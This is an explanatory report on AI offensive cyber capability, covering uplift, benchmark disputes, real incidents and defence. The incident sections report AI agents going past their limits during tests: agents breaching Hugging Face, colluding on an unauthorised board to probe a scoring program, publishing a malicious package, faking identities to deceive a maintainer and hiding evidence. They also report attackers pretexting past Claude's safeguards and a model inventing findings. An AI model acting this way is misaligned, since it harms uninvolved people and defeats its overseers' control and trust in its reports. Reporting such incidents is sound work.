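*Uplift* is how much better people perform with an AI system than without it. For a given person and task, it can be written as

uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

where P is the chance of success. Autonomous ability is the chance that the AI succeeds by itself. Either can be high while the other is low.

An expert who completes a task 95% of the time without AI can gain at most five percentage points, however good the model is. A novice might gain a lot from a model that couldn't finish the task alone but could explain a confusing error message. A very capable model may barely help a novice if it works only as a chatbot and the novice can't follow its instructions.

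Agents change this because they carry out the steps for the user. Anyone who can start an agent and leave it alone should do about as well as the agent does by itself. Once a model can complete whole attacks, how much it helps a novice depends mainly on whether the novice can get hold of it, set it up and get past its safeguards.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from RAND. The researchers gave the challenges from their earlier trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. In the trial, people with eight hours and a chatbot had almost never solved the harder ones. The researchers' instructions to the agents contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a program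 got stuck.

This is a large reversal, but the follow-up used newer models and ran them as agents instead of chatbots, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. At least one model also used progress that an earlier model had left on the target machine. No novices took part. The title's claim about novices assumes that they could install the software and give it similar instructions, which is plausible for many people, but the follow-up didn't measure it.

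Sperisen and colleagues concluded that puzzles and undefended machines are becoming too easy to be useful tests, and that future tests need defenders who can notice an attack and fight back. They acknowledged that such tests will cost much more and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview overhyped?

All these difficulties came up in the debate over Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, claiming a leap in both finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which offered up to $100 million in free use for securing important software. Some people in the security community dismissed the announcement as marketing. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video on the model had been criticised as alarmist, said he was "50/50" on whether its abilities had been overstated.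 He also argued in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the benchmarks on which it looked less impressive left important things out.

The sceptics had a good argument, because GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests and no catastrophe followed when OpenAI released it to the public.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while Anthropic's partners got a stronger one. Many tests were also too easy to show a difference between the models, since both scored near the maximum.

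Epoch AI then combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. It put the stronger version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These intervals are wide and overlap, so the index gives better evidence that Mythos Preview beat the trend than of how far it beat GPT-5.5. The gap between the two models is clearer on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one.

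The sceptics had a stronger case about finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on them. A start-up called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already found is easier than finding it in a large program, but the claim suggested that Mythos Preview's discoveries weren't entirely beyond other models.

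Results were similar for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its developers had already checked the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead developer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than the earlier tools.

Some evidence favoured the model. XBOW, a security company, tested it with ten experts and found that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. The Decoder reports that XBOW praised its precision "token-for-token", which partly answers the objection about spending. Mozilla thought the model was as good as an elite security researcher, though it found no new kinds of flaw. Cloudflare noted that it raised few false alarms. Mozilla and Cloudflare had received the model through Anthropic's programme, so they weren't entirely neutral.

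Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting software flaws. It thought the improvement in finding them was mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious. This can still matter a great deal, because people have to check every report.

OpenAI's Astra later exploited every flaw in ExploitBench and did well on flaws too recent for it to have read about, so the claim that the reported skill at exploitation was mostly marketing is no longer credible. But the sceptics were right that Anthropic's lead was small or brief. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had done better on The Last Ones than Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

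The results for finding flaws are less conclusive. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which several generations of AI models had already searched, so the curl case can't be taken as a sign that AI tools had already found nearly everything they could in well-checked software in general. But GPT-6 Cyber is a newer model from another company, so we can't infer from its result how many flaws Mythos Preview would have found on the same budget as its predecessors.

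No test can settle whether the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release means the model was less capable than its scores suggested. The release might also have caused little visible harm because the model's safeguards worked or because few attackers had yet learned to use it.

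## What has happened on real systems

Real break-ins are in some ways better evidence than tests, because nobody planted a flaw and someone may have been monitoring the system. Their main drawback is that outsiders seldom learn exactly what the AI did.

In some cases, a person uses AI to attack someone, and the outcome depends on the person's skill as well as the model's. In the others, an AI agent being tested attacks a real system that nobody authorised it to touch. Incidents during tests show more directly what a model can do alone, although the testers may have switched off its safeguards.

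### Extortion with Claude Code

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

The attacker used Claude Code for nearly every step, according to Help Net Security's *Waiting for AI superintelligence?*. According to Anthropic, the model scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones, collected passwords and helped the attacker get further into each network. It also chose which data to steal and read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. A model can very quickly search 100,000 stolen documents for the few that would embarrass their owner.

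The campaign didn't require a model that could defeat strong defences, because an attacker who scans thousands of systems can skip the well-protected ones and still find victims. The campaign took place in 2025, so criminals could evidently do serious harm with models much weaker than today's. It is unclear from this case how much of the skill was the attacker's own.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

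In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

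Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, such as to approve moving from scouting a network to exploiting it, or to decide which data to take. They got Claude to cooperate partly by pretending to work for a security firm that was testing its clients' defenses.

But a model that does 90% of the work may supply much less than 90% of the skill. Suppose a model spends nine hours scanning machines and reading files, and a person spends one hour choosing the target and deciding when to proceed. The model has done 90% of the work by time, but the attack may have depended on the person's decisions. The group had also built the software that connected Claude to its hacking tools, most of which were ordinary open-source programs.

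Claude made mistakes that a competent human colleague would probably not have made. It overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some security researchers doubted the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Critics also complained that Anthropic had left out the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies would need to look for the same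 intruders. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement, which first claimed that the model made thousands of requests per second and now says it made thousands in total, often several per second.

Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with Claude, so it was best placed to judge what the model did. Its critics were right that outsiders couldn't check the 80% to 90% figure. The attackers succeeded against a handful of about 30 targets, which also fits a model that was useful but unreliable.

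### Attack software that anyone can download

GTG-1002 had to build its own software to carry out attacks with Claude, but by autumn 2026 attackers could download similar software. The best-known example is ARTEX, a tool for *penetration testing*, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that a developer known as Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026, after adding a language model to an existing program for finding and scanning systems.

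Criminals soon adopted ARTEX. The developer closed the source code on 8 October, but people had already copied the project more than 12,000 times, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026).

The number of people attacking with such tools is harder to establish. The company Infrawatch found the tools running on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, but some of those machines presumably belong to legitimate testers. Censys, another company, found about 1,500 copies of ARTEX online, and TechRadar reports that roughly 10% of these were on machines that also ran a tool commonly used in attacks.

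State-backed groups use this software too. The Canadian centre cites a Microsoft finding that Storm-0940, a Chinese group, used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations. Markovic (2026) reports in *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* that Microsoft found hackers linked to China and North Korea using it. According to IT Pro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the security company CrowdStrike described a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, that used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. These figures count targets, so they may include attacks that failed.

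The Canadian centre says that cyberattacks are not yet fully autonomous. People still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation, while machines do more of the other work. Anthropic described much the same division of labour a year earlier, but far more attackers can now work this way.

### Attacks on three governments

In October and November 2026, the European Commission, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions and the Canadian government each discovered attacks that officials have linked to AI.

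| Target | What happened | What officials have said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | It detected an attack on 22 October and took several applications offline | It was "an AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available tool |
| DWP | It detected an attack on 26 November and took a range of services offline | AI tools appear to have enabled the attack |
| Canadian government | It discovered a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system on 28 November | The attackers appear to have used AI-enabled tools |

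The European Commission has gone furthest in confirming that AI played a part in an attack. *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said investigators had established AI's involvement. He would not name the tool or the attackers. Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX and that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had detected it.

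The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Regnier said there was no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller breach. The Commission knew of no ransom demand.

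The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, confirmed on 28 November that someone had deliberately attacked its systems. It gave no details of the source, according to Pylas (2026) in *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*. Payments continued, and the department had found no evidence that the attackers had compromised personal information.

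AI was first linked to the DWP attack two days later, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. Some news reports dropped the word "appeared". International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that the government hasn't publicly identified the tools or methods, and that its assessment shouldn't be mistaken for a completed forensic finding.

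Canada's foreign minister, Anita Anand, was similarly cautious, saying that the activity on government networks "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threats using AI-enabled tools", according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). The government didn't say at first whether the intruders had taken any data. Prime Minister Mark Carney later said that they had compromised some, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data*, an entry on a website that collects AI incidents. Canada did not link the attack to the European or British ones.

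"AI-enabled" can describe an attack in which an agent found a flaw, exploited it and moved through the network by itself, or one in which a person asked a chatbot to repair a broken script. Officials have described the disruption in much more detail than the break-ins, so the three cases are poor evidence of how skilled the AI was, though they are better evidence that attackers who use AI can disrupt large public institutions.

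Canada said in its statement that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, and that AI helped attackers find and use them more quickly. The admission is fairly credible, because we might expect a government that had just been attacked to emphasise how advanced the attackers were.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, without anyone telling them to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the intrusion between 11 and 13 July, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

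In August, METR published a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

The incident shows an ability that most tests don't measure, because they give the task to a single agent or a small team. Hundreds of agents could search different parts of a system and share what they found. If one agent found a working password, the others wouldn't have to find it again.

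Hugging Face is a technology company with live systems and staff to look after them, which makes it a more realistic target than a simulated network with no defenders. But METR's figures describe what the agents did, not how strong the company's defences were, so they can't show that Hugging Face was a hardened target. The company disclosed the break-in three days after it ended, so the agents did not avoid discovery for long.

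### Breaches during Anthropic's tests

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. The tests dated back to April. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

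Mythos 5 also produced a malicious package on PyPI, a public library where programmers download Python code, that ran on 15 systems. This is a *supply-chain attack*, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim will choose to install. It can succeed against a company with excellent network security because the company's own staff or software brings the harmful code inside. The attacker needs to make the package look useful or trustworthy, which is a different skill from exploiting a flaw in how a program handles memory.

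The breaches show that several Claude models, including at least one older than Mythos 5, could get into working organisations. But nobody had chosen these organisations for being difficult targets. A model that reaches real systems by accident may attack whatever looks easiest, in which case its success is little evidence of how it would do against a well-defended bank.

### AISI's incident of 28 July

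AISI's own tests went wrong in the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and found that an agent had been trying to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI had given seven models a challenge on simulated networks, with internet access turned on and the developers' filters against hacking turned off, according to its *Incident Report*.

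In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such an action, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs. These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one connected line of activity by Mythos 5.

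In the most serious case, the agent researched the open-source project's maintainers and created several fake identities, which it used to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious programs. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

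None of the most serious attempts succeeded. The maintainer rejected the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding.

The agent showed persistence and planning in deception, which Zero Energy couldn't measure. The open-source project had an important defense because a careful person reviewed each change. But the agent's failure against one maintainer doesn't show how it would do against a busy one who approves dozens of changes a day.

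The instructions in some runs wrongly led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its rules. This may have pushed them towards deception, but some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI also can't be certain when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. Whatever the agents believed, their actions tested their ability to deceive, and this time the deception failed.

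### How ordinary attackers get in

For comparison with these unusual cases, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks from September 2025 to August 2026, according to IT Pro. It gave support in 337 cases, of which 80 were nationally significant.

Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through one of four routes:

- exploiting an application that faces the public, like the complaints portal at the equipment-rental company;
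- phishing;
- logging in to a valid account, often with a stolen password;
- exploiting a remote service, such as the system that lets staff connect from home.

All four routes are old, but the route alone doesn't show how much skill the attacker needed. An attack through a public website falls under the first route whether it uses a zero-day or a three-year-old flaw that the owner never patched. *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK, reports that most successful attacks still rely on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and tricking people.

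Even capable states often use ordinary methods. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that the agency managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed about 75% were linked to states. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* says that state-linked intruders often used flaws for which a patch was already available. A state with a valuable zero-day has good reason to save it if an old flaw will do, because each use risks revealing it.

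The yearly totals don't show a surge in serious attacks during the period when AI hacking ability grew quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2025 review gives the figures for the two previous years.

| Year to August | Reports received | Cases needing support | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | – | – | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents fell by 61% in the latest year, to slightly below its 2024 level. This does not show that AI made no difference, because the totals also depend on what victims report and how the NCSC classifies it. More importantly, the count stops at the end of August. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. All three government attacks also came after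 the cut-off.

### How much skill an attacker needs

The NCSC's description of the new attacks suggests that many of them need little skill. It said that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents used tools already available to a typical attacker. Infosecurity Magazine lists the weaknesses as default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and faults in the interfaces through which programs exchange data. techUK reports that the NCSC, up to its November review, had seen no use of AI in real attacks that made a new class of attack possible.

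AI agents have an advantage over human attackers because they are more thorough and cost less. Suppose a company has 400 web addresses, and one belongs to a forgotten test server whose password nobody ever changed. A human attacker might try the main website and a few others, then move on to another company. An agent can try all 400 in an afternoon, so it can find the test server without being clever.

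An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they break into can also manage with a low success rate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of getting into any one organisation. If it tries 200, about as many as Vapor Panda targeted in 11 days, it will get into two on average, and if the attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of getting into at least one.

This explains how AI can already be dangerous even if the strong form of the claim isn't true. A criminal looking for any victim may need only a cheap model and patience. The NCSC says attackers are combining these frameworks with cheap open models, or with access bought from illegal resellers. They don't have to wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-6.2 Astra. A spy who wants a particular set of documents from a well-protected laboratory can't pick an easier target, so the difference between an average model and the best one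 could determine whether the attack succeeds.

The NCSC also found that the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that future versions might be stealthier. This fits Irregular's finding that evasion barely improved from one OpenAI model to the next. However, these records include only attacks that somebody noticed, so they may miss attackers who used a frontier model quietly and well. This is partly why most of the recorded attacks are noisy and aimed at easy targets.

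## How defence changes what the skill can achieve

The model that succeeded every time on Zero Energy might still fail against a company with current software and an alert security team. How easily an AI can break security therefore also depends on the defenders, many of whom now use AI.

### The race to patch

Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually reports it privately to the maker. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch, tests that it works without breaking anything else, and releases it. Each organisation that uses the program then has to notice the patch, test it on its own systems and install it. Researchers often give the maker 90 days before publishing the details, according to Mosk (2026) in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*.

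Publishing a patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. A patch for the museum kiosk would add a check on the length of names, and anyone who saw that check could guess what a long name does to an unpatched kiosk. The attacker then has to build an exploit before users install the patch.

Suppose three companies use the same payroll program, and its maker releases a patch for a security flaw. A human expert would need ten days to turn the patch into a working exploit, and an AI model would need 12 hours. Each company is exposed from when the attacker finishes the exploit until the company installs the patch. A company that installs the patch before then isn't exposed.

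| Time to install the patch | Exposure to the expert | Exposure to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20 days | 29.5 days |
| 5 days | None | 4.5 days |
| 8 hours | None | None |

The model matters most to the company that patches in five days, because that used to be fast enough. The slowest company was already patching too late. Even the fastest company, which patches in eight hours, might be too slow against a quicker model. GPT-5.5's successful exploits in ExploitGym took 50 minutes on average, though the test gave it an input that triggered the flaw. At that speed, the fastest company would be exposed for about seven hours.

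Real companies also update some machines late. A company that updates 98% of its 1,000 machines within eight hours still has 20 open to attack. Rushing updates is risky too, because a faulty patch can shut down a hospital's systems just as an intruder can.

Installing patches quickly doesn't help against a zero-day, because no patch exists yet. Mosk cites research showing that even after somebody detects an attack, the flaw stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34.

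Folha de Pernambuco's *Chefe da NCSC do Reino Unido afirma que o país enfrentará ataques* reports that governments and companies raced to make urgent updates in late October 2026, after researchers, with help from AI, discovered two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70% of the world's websites. In theory, an attacker could use the flaws to control a web server without a password. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* identifies the language as PHP and reports that the NCSC sent UK organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts about the flaws.

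### What Project Glasswing achieved

Defenders do better if they get the best flaw-finding model before attackers do. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave 12 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, early access to Claude Mythos Preview to defend their own software and open-source software. IBM joined in May, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in June.

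Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, measured the effect on the 12 partners and IBM by counting the flaws publicly disclosed in their products each month. Other AI tools were improving too, which could also have raised disclosures, so he compared the change at these 13 firms with the change at firms without access. If disclosures tripled at the first group and rose by half at the second, he would estimate that access had doubled them.

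Mosk's main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules bar from using its models. Relative to them, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 per firm per month on top of the usual 29. High-impact flaws rose by about 150%. When he reran the analysis as if the project had started a year earlier, he found no effect, which suggests that the two groups' disclosure rates weren't already diverging.

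The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are mostly smaller and follow different disclosure rules. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the evidence for it was weaker, significant only at the 10% level by the standard calculation.

The gap between 120% and 40% is partly due to timing. The second comparison stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have gained access in June. The estimated increase against the Chinese firms was also small at first. It was about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and generally larger after that. Large firms outside China could also use better public models than the Chinese firms could, which would lower the second estimate further.

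The clearest sign that the model helped is the increase in flaws that the firms' own security teams found. The average firm went from publishing about four of these a month to 32.

Finding more flaws didn't measurably slow the fixing of publicly disclosed ones, but many hadn't been disclosed. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, and at that rate 10,000 flaws would take nearly two years to disclose. Fixing flaws may now take longer than finding them.

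The effect on attacks is much less certain. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms, from a starting level of 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws didn't detectably change compared with the other large firms. The share can fall just because the total number of flaws rises. If a firm has two exploited flaws out of 100 one year and two out of 220 the next, the share falls by more than half while the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

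A benefit may appear later, since attackers had probably developed many of that period's zero-days before the project began. So far, the study shows that the firms found and fixed far more flaws, and it found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers. It doesn't show that users became safer, and Mosk couldn't observe whether they installed the patches.

### Who gains in the long run

Optimists about defence argue that a program's makers see its code first, and that a mature program contains a limited number of flaws. Once the makers fix a flaw, attackers can't use it against updated copies. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively." Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, after finding 22 in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'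 for UK cyber security*.

However, GPT-6 Cyber later found another 81 serious flaws in Firefox. Some may have been too subtle for the earlier models, and others may have come with new code.

Simple arithmetic shows why new code matters. If a program has 400 flaws and each check finds half of those present, four checks leave 25. But if programmers add 30 new flaws between checks, the number left never settles below about 30. In general, if each check finds a share f of the flaws and programmers add n between checks, the number remaining after a check settles at

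n(1 − f)/f

If the check finds 90% of the flaws instead of half, about three remain. A better model therefore helps even if programmers keep making mistakes, particularly if the software's maker runs it before release, because most of the flaws then never reach users.

The few flaws that remain also tend to be ones that a model of that quality misses. An attacker with the same model or a weaker one would have trouble finding them too, but might find some with a larger budget. Astra could work out most of the programs in SRE-Bench without their source code, so the maker's lasting advantage is having the program before anyone else.

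Pessimists point out that a fix in the latest version does not protect old copies still in use. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, blamed organisations for "tech on the cheap", including outdated systems that they keep running for one more year. Older industrial equipment may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections, according to IT Pro. The NCSC's incident records support this argument, since most successful attacks still use familiar weaknesses.

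Better flaw-finding can make things worse for organisations that patch slowly. Suppose a company receives four important patches a month and is exposed for 4.5 days each time. It then has an average of 0.6 exploitable flaws open at once. If the number of patches rises by 120% and the company patches no faster, the average rises to 1.3. This leaves the company worse off only if attackers would not have found the extra flaws anyway.

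According to techUK, the NCSC expects AI to widen this divide, as well-resourced organisations gain most from AI-enabled defence and those with old technology and little money become more attractive targets. Those poorer organisations can get help, though. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two UK government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems.

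There is less evidence about new code. Mosk counted the flaws that firms disclosed, not the flaws that remain or the new ones that programmers are adding. His results also come from a period when attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, so they can't show what happens once both sides have equally good models. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027.

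The optimists have the better case about a browser that updates itself overnight and whose maker can afford the best models. The pessimists are more convincing about a water company's controller that nobody can patch, because better flaw-finding won't make it safer until somebody replaces or isolates it.

### Preventing whole kinds of flaw

The NCSC believes defenders can't keep pace with AI by finding and manually patching every flaw. It wants technology that prevents whole classes of flaw and limits the damage from the rest.

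*Memory-safe languages*, such as Rust and Java, automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory set aside for a piece of data. If the museum had used one, a 17-letter name might have crashed the kiosk, but it wouldn't have produced a staff badge. A memory-safe language wouldn't have stopped the online shop from showing customers other people's orders, because that flaw has nothing to do with memory.

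Between January 2024 and September 2026, memory flaws made up 36% of the flaws disclosed in the Glasswing firms' products and 17% of those disclosed across all software. Removing them would therefore help a great deal but leave attackers many other flaws to look for. When the firms gained access to Mythos Preview, their disclosures of other kinds of flaw rose at least as much as those of memory flaws. Rewriting old programs to remove memory flaws is also slow and expensive.

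*Formal verification* can go further. Programmers state mathematically what a program must do, then use a computer to check a proof that it does so for every possible input. Testing the kiosk with 1,000 names shows only that it handles those names, whereas a proof could show that no name of any length can change the staff slot. If the proof and its assumptions are correct, even a superintelligence couldn't find a name that changes it.

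But a proof covers only what the programmers thought to state. If nobody wrote down that customers may see only their own orders, the shop's program could pass verification and still have the flaw. An encryption program could be provably correct and still leak its key through the flicker of a power light, because the proof doesn't cover the light's brightness. Proofs also take a lot of skilled work, so programmers have mostly reserved them for small, critical programs.

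*Isolation* limits what an intruder gains from one successful exploit. A firewall might stop the equipment-rental company's complaints portal from connecting to the accounts department. Extra barriers help less if one stolen administrator password opens them all. Barriers can also have flaws. Astra escaped from a browser's sandbox, and a router error let the models skip part of Zero Energy.

*Monitoring* gives defenders a chance to remove an intruder who got past the other protections. If a security team had a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an attack, one that took 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would succeed unnoticed about 1% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the figure would rise to 20%, and at its fastest time to 57%. Faster models can therefore make monitoring less effective even if they are no stealthier.

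### The NCSC's forecast and advice

In November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review alongside an assessment of the threat to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure by 2028. *Ransomware* locks a victim's files until they pay. The NCSC also expects hostile states to use AI routinely, and thinks China is best placed to use it against British infrastructure, according to *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* in The Straits Times.

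The agency thinks AI is more likely to make existing kinds of attack faster and larger than to create entirely new ones. According to RUSI, the agency believes attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. The attacks on governments in autumn 2026 make this forecast easy to believe. "AI-powered malware" is a loose description, so the ransomware forecast could come true without an AI carrying out the whole attack.

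The NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would shorten the already brief time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, according to Tech Monitor. Mosk couldn't yet estimate this for the Glasswing firms, because attackers had first exploited only five of their flaws from the launch period within 90 days after disclosure.

The NCSC's advice became more urgent in December, after the Zero Energy results. Haigh based his view that the newest models could "perhaps" break into some UK networks on the security practices the agency commonly encounters. He advised organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier and to:

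- disconnect services from the internet if they don't need to be there, and record who owns the rest;
- patch vulnerabilities within hours, not days;
- monitor continuously, and prepare to isolate and restore machines;
- replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume in the meantime that an intruder may already be inside;
- use passkeys where possible, protect administrator accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse for an attack.

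Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The first two measures work well together because a company that cannot patch 1,000 machines in eight hours might still manage the 30 that strangers can reach from the internet. Replacing old systems is likely to be hardest, because the organisations that depend on them often have the least money.

### Restricted access as a way to buy time

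Other AI companies also limit who can use their strongest models for security work. OpenAI expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*, and offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that Google said it would let only vetted security experts use Gemini.

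These restrictions give defenders time to fix flaws before similar skill becomes widely available, but open-weight models are only months behind. With a six-month head start, defenders who find a flaw on the first day can give the software's maker 90 days to prepare a patch and users another three months to install it. If they find the flaw in the fourth month, attackers may catch up before the 90 days are over.

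Restricted access also leaves out defenders who need the help. Chinese and Russian firms couldn't join Glasswing, although people in other countries use their products, and independent researchers had no access either. Some of the benefit still reached firms outside Glasswing. Compared with researchers who had not worked on the Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They had to find those flaws with weaker, publicly available models.
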